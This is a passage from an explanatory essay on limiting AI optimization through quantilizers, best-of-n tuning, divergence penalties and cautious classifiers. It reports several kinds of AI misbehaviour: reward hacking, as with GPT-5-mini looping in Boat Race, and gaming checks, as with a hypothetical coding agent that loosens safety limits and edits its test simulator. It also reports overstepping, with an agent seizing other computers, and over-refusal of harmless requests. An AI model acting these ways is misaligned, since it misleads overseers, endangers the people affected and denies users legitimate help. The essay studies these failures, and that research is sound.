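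The pinball result is surprising because only that game meets the conditions of the quantilizer's guarantee. Trapping the ball can only make the true score lower than the proxy score, while in the other two games the true score can differ from the proxy in either direction. But the guarantee only sets a minimum for the true value, so a quantilizer can meet it without improving on imitation. The guarantee also assumes that the agent samples exactly from the top fraction of the base distribution, whereas Carey had only a limited number of recorded games and the networks copied them imperfectly.

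Both problems were probably worst in Video Pinball, where the network had to learn from images of the screen. The top 1% of its 380 games left about four for training, compared with 38 in Hopper. In Hopper and Mountain Car, the proxy score rose as q fell, so the networks learned to play more like the selected games. Video Pinball showed no clear trend, and a quantilizer has no advantage over imitation if training on higher-scoring games doesn't raise even the proxy score.

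The quantilizer failed in Mountain Car for a different reason. The proxy score rose but the true score did not improve, perhaps because a player who lingers on the right collects more proxy reward than one who finishes at once. In Hopper, the human games with the most forward lean were also better games. Whether a quantilizer improves on imitation therefore depends on how well the proxy ranks *human* attempts and whether enough good attempts remain to learn from.

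### Why best-of-n improves and then declines

One of Carey's problems doesn't arise with language models, because a developer can draw thousands of samples directly from the base distribution. Most experiments have used best-of-n or a variation of it. Best-of-n is similar to a quantilizer because it can make an output at most n times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

As n rises, the winner comes from higher and higher in the reward model's ranking. With u again standing for an output's rank from 0 to 1, a slightly larger n takes probability away from outputs ranked below

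u = e^(−1/n)

and gives it to those above. This dividing line is at the 37th percentile for n = 1, the 90th for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. The first few increases mostly replace poor outputs with decent ones. Later increases replace good outputs with those at the very top, and if the reward model overrates these, true quality falls.

Expected true quality often has a single peak as n rises. Khalaf and colleagues explain this using a theorem about such averages by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. As n rises, the winner's expected true quality can cross any given level no more often than true quality itself does from the bottom of the ranking to the top. If true quality rises with rank up to some point and then falls, it crosses any level at most twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. Expected true quality therefore does the same, so it can't rise, fall and then rise again.

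Khalaf and colleagues state their result for any true reward within fixed limits, but it can fail if true quality has two peaks along the ranking. Suppose the good outputs are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 1%, and the rest are useless. Best-of-n then picks a good output 41% of the time at n = 1, 63% at n = 3, 29% at n = 25 and 87% at n = 200. A developer who stopped testing at 25 would wrongly conclude that 3 was the best choice.

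If true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, it can improve throughout, decline throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer can't tell which pattern applies from the proxy score, because the score rises with n in every case.

### Finding the stopping point

Khalaf and colleagues developed an algorithm called HedgeTune that looks for the best n. It works as follows:

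1. Take a sample of outputs and give each one two scores, one from the reward model and one from a trusted measure of true quality.
2. Replace each reward model score with the output's rank u.
3. Calculate how expected true quality changes with n, and find the point where the change is zero.

If r(u) is the true quality of an output with rank u, that point is the n that satisfies

∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

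One scored sample is enough to estimate the result for every n, so the developer doesn't have to run best-of-n separately for each value. In an invented example, true quality is u − u¹⁹, which rises until about the 85th percentile and then falls to zero at the top. Expected true quality is then

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 19).

This is 0.45 at n = 1 and peaks at 0.63 at n = 4. It falls to 0.15 at n = 100, although the winner's average rank is 0.99.

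HedgeTune can also adjust two softer versions of best-of-n. *Soft best-of-n* draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). At λ = 0, each output is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. A developer can therefore keep n fixed and adjust λ to control how much the reward model influences the choice.

*Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number of outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The number is 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. This multiplies the probability of an output with rank u by

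(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1)).

Khalaf and colleagues introduced Best-of-Poisson to closely approximate the distribution with the highest expected proxy score for a given KL divergence, which is usually very hard to sample from. When the scores are ranks, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum needed for the same expected score.

Like the quantilizer, both versions limit how much more likely an output can become. Soft best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as before, and best-of-Poisson at most μ + 1 times. The limits on expected hidden loss therefore still hold, with n or μ + 1 in place of 1/q.

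In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately built a flaw into the proxy score. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt with a small language model. The proxy score matched the true score except among the top-ranked responses, where true quality fell as the proxy score rose. When the flaw affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

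Their second experiment used flaws that arose in training. The researchers trained very small reward models, the proxies, to predict the preferences of a larger one, AlpacaRM, whose scores they treated as true quality. They trained each proxy on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. They then used the proxies to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In runs where true quality rose and then fell, they could find the peak by tuning n or μ, and soft best-of-n kept performance near the peak at larger n. Where a proxy's scores conflicted with AlpacaRM's throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

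HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration. They could come from a reward model that takes too much compute to use every time, or from a strong language model acting as a judge. A developer who has only people's preferences between pairs of answers can try several settings and compare the results. Yu, Wu and Block's penalty for unfamiliar answers reduced a similar decline without any true scores.

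This dependence limits HedgeTune's usefulness for safety. A harm that the judge also misses has no effect on the chosen n. The sample must also include enough of the top-ranked outputs that best-of-n will reach, roughly the top 0.1% for n = 1,000.

### A limit that holds as sampling increases

In best-of-n, the same number determines how many outputs the program examines and how strongly it selects among them. The algorithm in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* separates the two. N is the number of draws, and β sets the strength of a chi-squared penalty. The procedure is:

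1. Draw N outputs and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the weights, max(0, (score − λ)/β), average 1.
3. Go through the outputs in order, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

Once N is large enough, further draws only bring the result closer to the distribution that β defines, so a developer can use all available computation without making the selection more extreme.

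The reason for using chi-squared divergence is that it limits how much the reward model's errors can matter. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on ordinary outputs, meaning the square root of its average squared error. If a new distribution P replaces the base distribution D, then

average error under P ≤ ε × √(Σ P(a) × P(a)/D(a)).

The sum is the average probability ratio used to calculate chi-squared divergence. For a quantilizer it is 1/q, so with q = 0.1 the average error can be at most 3.2 times ε. The earlier limit on hidden loss allowed a tenfold increase because it assumed only that the average loss was small. Limiting the average *squared* error restricts rare, enormous errors more tightly.

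In the worst case, best-of-n has a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), even with the best choice of n. The chi-squared method makes the shortfall proportional to ε, and the paper proves that no method can do better in general. If ε is 0.001 and the other factors are about 1, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the chi-squared method.

The difference was smaller in experiments. The researchers drew about 20,000 responses per question from several small language models and tested four reward models. The table shows results for one language model, Mistral-7B, as the percentage change in accuracy compared with its ordinary answers.

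| Test | Smallest reward model: chi-squared, best-of-8,192 | Largest reward model: chi-squared, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | +4%, −12% | +53%, +64% |
| MMLU (college math and chemistry) | +1%, −2% | +25%, +22% |
| MATH (harder math) | +10%, −20% | +91%, +102% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 made Mistral less accurate on GSM8K and MATH, while the chi-squared method gave small gains. With the largest, the chi-squared method's added caution made it clearly less accurate than best-of-8,192 on GSM8K. The differences on MMLU, and on MATH with the largest reward model, are well within the margin of error.

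The comparison also gives the chi-squared method an advantage, because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n does about as well when n is chosen well. They suspect this is because every answer in these tests is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly ideal in that case. The evidence so far supports the chi-squared method mainly as protection against drawing too many samples.

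### Which distance should designers limit?

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compared several limits on optimization during reinforcement learning. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with true reward in the situations a base policy encounters. They define reward hacking as what happens when an agent optimizes such a proxy and earns less true reward than the base policy.

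Their main theorem gives a guaranteed improvement for any new policy. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × X)),

where r is the correlation and X is the average probability ratio minus 1, or twice the chi-squared divergence as defined earlier. The last term grows as the new policy moves away from the base policy, and it grows faster when the correlation is weak.

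The formula also applies to a quantilizer that makes a single choice. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the top half averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean and the top tenth averages 1.75. When the proxy's correlation with true reward is 0.8, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a guaranteed gain of 0.25 standard deviations in true reward, but one with q = 0.1 has no guaranteed gain. When the correlation is 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 0.40 for q = 0.5 and 0.50 for q = 0.1, so a better proxy permits stronger selection.

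For an agent that takes many steps, designers also have to decide what to compare between its policy and the base policy. Developers of language models usually compare the probabilities of *actions*, but small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy, yet leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare how often each policy visits each *state* and takes each action there. Kosoy's version of quantilization also limits changes in the time spent in each state, but it uses the largest change instead of an average.

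Nobody can calculate these visiting rates exactly in a complex simulation, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated them by training a second network to distinguish the agent's situations from those of the base policy. When the network can easily tell them apart, the agent has probably reached a situation that is rare under the base policy, and the training procedure subtracts a penalty from the reward.

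They tested the limits in five settings:

- **Traffic:** the agent controls a few self-driving cars. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward depends on total commuting time. Without a limit, the cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely.
- **Pandemic:** the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- **Glucose:** the agent gives insulin, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
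- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear watered.
- **Chat:** a language model learns from a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better.

| Setting | Base policy | No limit | Actions, KL | Actions, chi-squared | States and actions, KL | States and actions, chi-squared |
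|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |

Without a limit, the agent did worse than the base policy in every setting. Limiting states as well as actions made the most difference in the glucose simulation, where limiting actions alone brought no improvement. With both limited, the agent came close to one trained on the true reward, which scored −43.4. In the chat setting, each reply counts as a single action, so the two kinds of limit are the same.

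The case for chi-squared over KL divergence is weaker. Chi-squared did much better only in the tomato environment. In the chat setting its advantage was 0.13, less than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. When the researchers compared only the states visited and ignored actions, KL divergence did slightly better in the pandemic simulation. However, they report that penalties based on chi-squared divergence, or on states, worked over a wider range of strengths. A wider range is useful because designers usually can't find the best strength by measuring true reward, which the researchers could do in their simulations.

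None of these comparisons included the quantilizer's own limit, so they can't show whether a chi-squared penalty works better than a quantilizer. In theory, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee if designers know only the average hidden loss of the base distribution, while chi-squared divergence is the natural choice if they can estimate the proxy's average squared error.

### Language-model agents on a grid

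Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned an older set of grid-based safety tests into text that language models can read. Every training run included a small, fixed KL penalty, and none tested a quantilizer. The experiment shows how easily an agent can exploit a proxy when the limit is weak, but it can't show what a stronger limit would achieve.

One of the tests, Boat Race, rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The intended task is to complete laps, but the agent can also earn the reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. GPT-5-mini did this without any extra training. In one run, its reasoning included the observation that it had been going back and forth, but it continued anyway.

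Çağatan and Zhao then trained four open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models scored badly on both the proxy and the true measure, without the gap that training later produced. After training on Boat Race, the two largest reached about 22 on the proxy but stayed near 0 on the true measure, where completing laps earns about 50. In another test, where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, the largest model reached about 40 on the proxy and 25 on the true measure.

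The researchers tried to make the models explore more. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe shortcut but did not prevent it, and a longer record of past moves did not help. The researchers also added a bonus for random word choice. A small bonus did not affect the exploits, and one ten times as large made the models write incoherently. Varying individual words rarely leads to a different overall plan, just as Everitt and colleagues' agents gained little from random actions when most actions led to the same faulty state.

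A quantilizer that chose among whole attempts by the untrained models would probably not have solved Boat Race either. These models found the back-and-forth loop immediately, and Çağatan and Zhao report that training never produced a completed lap to learn from, so the attempts with the highest proxy scores would have consisted largely of loops. A better base distribution could help. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without training or a description of the task. It averaged 48 on the true measure and had a higher proxy score than the trained models, so a quantilizer sampling from its attempts would have had good ones to choose from.

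## How much capability does each approach give up?

We can compare the approaches using the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely plans. Plan i scores i/10, and only plan 1,000, the loophole, has a hidden loss, which is 1,000 points. The best harmless plan is plan 999, which scores 99.9. We measure the capability an approach gives up by how far its results fall short of 99.9.

Suppose a conservative rule blocks the 200 highest-scoring plans because they look unfamiliar. A maximizer restricted to the other 800 picks plan 800, which is worth 80. The rule has excluded one bad plan but also 199 good ones, the best of which is worth 19.9 points more than plan 800.

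The rule may also be faulty. If there is one chance in ten that it lets the loophole through, a maximizer behind it averages

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−900) = −18.

A satisficer that picks at random among the 201 plans scoring at least 80 gets an average actual value of about 85.0, while one that picks the highest-scoring plan gets −900. If the AI thinks of 99 variations on the loophole, a third of the plans that pass the threshold are harmful, and the random satisficer's average falls to about −240. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 still averages about 85, because the loophole's original base probability is divided among the loophole and its variations.

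The ranking of the designs changes when the loophole's hidden loss is larger. The table gives each design's average true value for hidden losses of 1,000 and 100,000. The faulty rule lets the loophole through one time in ten.

| Design | Hidden loss of 1,000 | Hidden loss of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | −900 | −99,900 |
| Imitation | 49 | −50 |
| Satisficer, random choice among scores of at least 80 | 85 | −408 |
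| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 85 | −410 |
| Perfect rule with a maximizer | 80 | 80 |
| Faulty rule with a maximizer | −18 | −9,918 |
| Faulty rule with a quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 71 | 9.6 |

With the larger loss, every quantilizer averages below zero, and imitation is the least bad. A maximizer with the faulty rule does far worse, because it takes the loophole whenever the rule permits it. A quantilizer with the same rule has a positive average. It picks from about 160 permitted plans, so when the rule fails, it takes the loophole only about once in 160 attempts. Raising q to 0.56 increases the average to about 35.

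When the hidden loss is only 1,000, the combination scores about 14 points lower than the quantilizer alone. It also works best if the two safeguards fail for different reasons. A rule and an imitator that learned from the same data may fail in the same cases. If the imitator makes the loophole ten times as likely as any other plan, the combination's average score with the larger loss falls from 9.6 to about −545.

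### Harmless requests that models refuse

Nobody has measured how often a capable agent using a conservative concept would wrongly reject acceptable cases, but several groups have measured how often language models refuse harmless requests. The two are only roughly comparable, because language models usually learn refusal from examples of harm, not from a narrow rule around approved cases.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 research prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that posed the same kind of task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

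The models that refused most often weren't the best at recognizing risk. Grok 4.20's refusal rate was 79 percentage points higher on the riskiest targets than on the ordinary proteins, the largest difference of any model, although six models refused more often overall. Kimi K2.6 refused the most, but both it and Grok refused every time on a separate set of 15 prompts that openly sought harm. Even the riskiest of the main prompts described legitimate research, so refusing them wasn't always right.

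*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open models between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts in one test and produced unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones. Airavata-7B did worse on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%. These models are older and mostly small, but the result suggests that many needless refusals come from poorly distinguishing harmless prompts from harmful ones and don't make the model safer.

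Making a given boundary more cautious still rules out some harmless actions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models, which refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. Across all the models, those that refused more harmless instructions didn't tend to commit fewer safety violations. But within families of models that rarely committed violations, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

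Refusals reduce an AI's capability more when a task has many steps. Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can stop an entire automated research pipeline. If a rule wrongly blocks each step with an independent 5% chance, and the AI has no alternatives, it completes a 20-step plan only 36% of the time. A conservative planner would therefore need a person available to approve unusual steps, or a much lower rate of false rejections than a chatbot needs.

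### A deliberately wide boundary

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a closer comparison, because the company deliberately blocked more than just dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, including a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, detected these queries and sent them to a less capable model.

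Before the launch, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. An average can hide this difference, because if the weaker model scored ten points lower on the affected tasks, the general index would fall by only 0.8 points, but a biologist would almost never get the stronger model's help with biology questions.

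Anthropic later restored some of the lost capability. In August, it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in more detail, retrained it and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. Biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to that model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

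More capable models can also need wider safety margins. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the company chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the new model was better at it. The classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Vetted users can get the same model with looser safeguards under the name Mythos 5.1, which lets them do some work that the classifiers would otherwise block.

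### What samples cost

A quantilizer needs about 1/q samples for each choice, and each additional sample improves the choice by less. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average choice is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean with q = 0.1, 2.67 with q = 0.01 and 3.37 with q = 0.001. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 takes ten times as much computation and adds 0.9 standard deviations, while the next tenfold increase adds 0.7.

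Drawing a hundred samples may be practical if a program can write and score each plan in seconds, but it may be impractical if scoring a plan requires a laboratory experiment. A conservative rule increases the number of samples needed, because the program discards every sample that the rule rejects. In the combined case above, the rule permits 80% of the plans and the quantilizer uses the best fifth of those, so each choice takes about six samples.

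Protecting against harms that build up over time means giving up more capability. The earlier share-trading agent samples about 100 actions in ten days if it picks from the top tenth each day. An agent that samples ten complete ten-day plans also generates 100 daily actions, but it earns less. To match the daily agent's average earnings, it would have to sample more than a billion plans. The upper limit on its chance of choosing a harmful plan would then be more than a billion times the base probability of such plans, so it would lose most of its protection.

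Training a network to imitate the best samples, as Carey did with recorded games, would shift the work from each choice to training, but the network might copy them imperfectly. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* instead proposes training AIs to value extra money or computing power less as they gain more of it. Such an AI would prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one of the article's authors called training a quantilizer an open problem and noted that an AI with this kind of risk aversion could still maximize expected utility.

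### Solutions out of reach

Some solutions are too rare in the base distribution for a quantilizer to find. Suppose people trying to cure a disease would succeed once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose a working cure at most once in ten million attempts, however highly the cure scores. For the quantilizer to choose a cure half the time, q must be at most two in a billion. Each choice then takes about 500 million samples, and a harmful plan can become up to 500 million times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

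The limit applies equally to good and bad plans. If designers want at least an even chance of a solution and a guarantee that a particular disaster has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance, the disaster must be at least 500 times rarer than the solution in the base distribution. This is easy to satisfy for an ordinary paint job, but when the task is to find a cure that no person has come close to finding, nobody knows whether the cure or the disaster is rarer.

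A conservative planner has similar trouble with a cure unlike anything people have approved. A satisficer can find such a cure if it searches far enough, but then nothing keeps it from choosing harmful plans that are just as unusual.

Designers could raise the chance of success with a better base distribution, such as the behavior of leading researchers. They could also divide the work into steps. If a solution takes ten steps and a good researcher would choose each correctly 10% of the time, the whole solution has a base probability of one in ten billion. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth at each step could find it every time, provided that the correct choices score highest. But the same repeated selection led the trading agent to borrow heavily ten days in a row. People would have to check the intermediate results, which takes time and works only for harms they can recognize.

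An AI that stays within what people might do can still be valuable, since many copies could work around the clock and much faster than people. But running more copies also makes a rare disaster more likely. A disaster with a probability of one in 10,000 per task has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in 10,000 independent tasks.

### How much information would a safe goal need?

Designers could avoid all these losses of capability by giving a maximizer a good enough goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information this would take. The paper considers goals that depend only on outcomes and that the designers fix before the agent learns about the world. The agent then takes the plan that scores highest.

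Their definition of catastrophe compares acting at random with competently pursuing a random goal. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal will do all it can to rearrange the world, probably with terrible results. They set a safety threshold somewhere between these two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic, so an agent has to be competent to cause a catastrophe.

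Suppose true value can't exceed 1. Let v be the safety threshold and b the average value of pursuing a random goal, plus an allowance for how much that value varies. Let a be the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable agent could bring that outcome about. If a maximizer is to reach the threshold, its goal must contain at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

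bits of information about what the designers want. The part in square brackets grows as b falls toward zero. The factor 1/a arises because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they need a long list of safe alternatives.

The size of the bound depends mainly on a. With v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which designers could easily provide. If a is one in a trillion, it is about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues apply their result to a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, where an outcome is the complete future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

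The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome provides no information about any other. Real goals violate this assumption, since a designer who says that blackouts are bad has given information about the value of countless records. The researchers therefore prove a second version for groups of outcomes with the same value, where a is the chance of reaching any member of a group. If a capable agent could almost always reach some group, 1/a is close to 1 and the bound in the example above drops to about 2.3 bits. They argue that this factor would stay large if actions had predictable results and all members of a group were possible in the same circumstances. A broad group such as "the grid keeps running" may not meet these conditions, so the result is less decisive for goals that generalize well.

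### Just enough optimization

A limited agent can benefit from a much less informative goal. Marklund and colleagues start with P₀, an even mixture of the best plans available to someone who knows nothing about the world or the designers' wishes. Their limited agent chooses the distribution P over plans that maximizes

λ × expected proxy score − KL(P‖P₀),

where λ is the optimization pressure. They prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the goal may contain, there is some goal within that budget, and some value of λ, for which the agent does better on average than P₀. The only condition is that the plans in P₀ sometimes differ in true value. If the budget is also below the bound in their first theorem, a maximizer with the same goal falls below the safety threshold, so the limited agent beats both the maximizer and the starting point.

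As the optimization pressure λ rises from zero, expected true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and true value under P₀. If better plans tend to have higher scores, this covariance is positive, so a little optimization raises expected true value.

The theorem doesn't guarantee this for every goal the designers might have. In the thousand-plan example, the covariance is about 783 when the loophole's hidden loss is 1,000, so gentle pressure helps. With a hidden loss of 100,000, it is about −4,160, and even the gentlest pressure of this kind makes the average worse. The theorem also gives no minimum for the improvement, which could be very small.

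Choosing λ is hard because true value can fall suddenly. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that designers of general-purpose AI can't predict where this will happen, since training never captures their intentions exactly and nobody can describe the remaining errors mathematically. They conclude that these systems need a principled limit on optimization. The best-of-n experiments showed that developers can find a good stopping point for qualities they can measure, but the argument is stronger for harms that no test detects.

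Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an AI also limits the value it can produce, and they say that how to reduce the risk without this loss is an important open problem. One possible solution is to keep updating the goal while the agent works. The designers would then only have to judge the situations that arise, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. People would have to supply less information at the start but more later.

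### Where is hard optimization acceptable?

An agent can optimize hard without much risk when its proxy objective leaves out almost nothing that matters. Computer-checked proofs come close to this. A proof checker verifies every step, so a strange proof that passes is as valid as a familiar one, and developers can generate a million attempts and keep whichever passes. A quantilizer with a large q would only make a valid proof harder to find.

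Some hidden loss remains even here. The formal statement may not match the theorem the mathematicians had in mind, or the checker may contain a bug. An agent rewarded for proofs might also take over other people's computers to speed up its search, and checking the proof would not reveal this. Hard optimization is therefore safest when the system has fixed computing resources, can only write text for the checker, and cannot alter the checker.

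Ordinary software rarely meets these conditions. In Marklund and colleagues' example, the designers score the coding agent on the number of power outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces shutdowns, and modifies the simulator so its code still passes. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

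Designers could separate the two kinds of work. A maximizer might search for a proof that a control program never exceeds a certain voltage, while people or a more limited agent decide whether to install it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google DeepMind, makes a related case for giving AI systems well-defined tasks and a fixed set of resources. It argues that this may not sacrifice too much value, because problems such as curing diseases mostly require expertise and rarely full autonomy. But a proof checker can't find a candidate drug's side effects, so much of the most valuable work would still fall to people or more limited agents.

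### DeepMind's assessment

Shah and colleagues expect satisficers and quantilizers to have a "significant performance cost" because these designs restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly. They don't expect the added safety to be worth the lost performance. They also note that most ways of limiting optimization haven't been tested in leading AI systems, and they call for more experiments to measure the trade-off and find out whether these methods can be made competitive.

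Their objection is strongest when a single limit covers every decision. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 passes up the best option even when every option is harmless. A design that optimized hard in checked domains and used a small q for low-risk choices would give up less capability, but its designers would have to know in advance which choices were low-risk.

The measured loss in performance also depends on whether researchers score the proxy objective or true value. In the original thousand-plan example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 scores about 5 points less than a maximizer on the proxy, but its true value is 985 points higher. A benchmark that uses the proxy would show only the 5-point loss. In several of the experiments described earlier, a limited agent obtained more true reward than an unlimited one, so limiting optimization can improve performance when the proxy is badly flawed. Those experiments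 used small models or simulations, and they don't show how much performance a leading model with a much better proxy would lose.

Shah and colleagues name one exception, a method that limits how far ahead the agent optimizes. In training, the agent gets no credit for consequences beyond a short horizon. Instead, a trusted overseer rewards each step for how promising it looks. Suppose an agent writes tests and then code. It would gain nothing in training from writing tests that are easy to cheat, because the later reward for passing them would not affect how it learned to write them. The overseer might also rate weak tests poorly, even without noticing the planned exploit.

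*MONA* (2025), which introduced the method, treats changing the length of the horizon as an imprecise way to trade safety against performance. A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, and an agent with a short one can still carry out a multi-step exploit by accident. The paper considers accidental exploits much less dangerous than planned ones. The agent also has no incentive to start a brilliant plan if the overseer can't recognize it from its early steps.

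### Would developers accept the loss?

Fable 5 provides some evidence that a developer will temporarily accept a large loss of usefulness from a crude limit if it allows an earlier launch. Anthropic expected the biology safeguards to frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It compared releasing the model with these safeguards to releasing it later, rather than to releasing it without restrictions, and estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

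Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the September update was expected to reduce cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users. The episode shows that a developer has commercial reasons to narrow a cautious boundary. It doesn't prove that Anthropic gave up safety to keep customers, because better classifiers may explain much of the reduction.

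Competition can weaken limits further. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines company policies that let a developer lower its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. The rationale is that this adds little to the total risk. GovAI warns that a company may misjudge its competitor's model or safeguards, and that accidents are likely to increase with the number of users even if another unsafe model is already available. Repeated comparisons with competitors could erode standards across the industry.

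A developer may also bear only part of the harm it causes. Suppose the developer in the thousand-plan example receives the full proxy score but bears only 1% of the hidden loss. It does best for itself at q = 0.014, which gives it an average of about 98.6. The true value, which includes everyone else's losses, is then about 29, compared with 85.9 at the best q for society. If the law made the developer bear 10% of the loss, it would choose a q of about 0.045, and the true value would rise to about 75.
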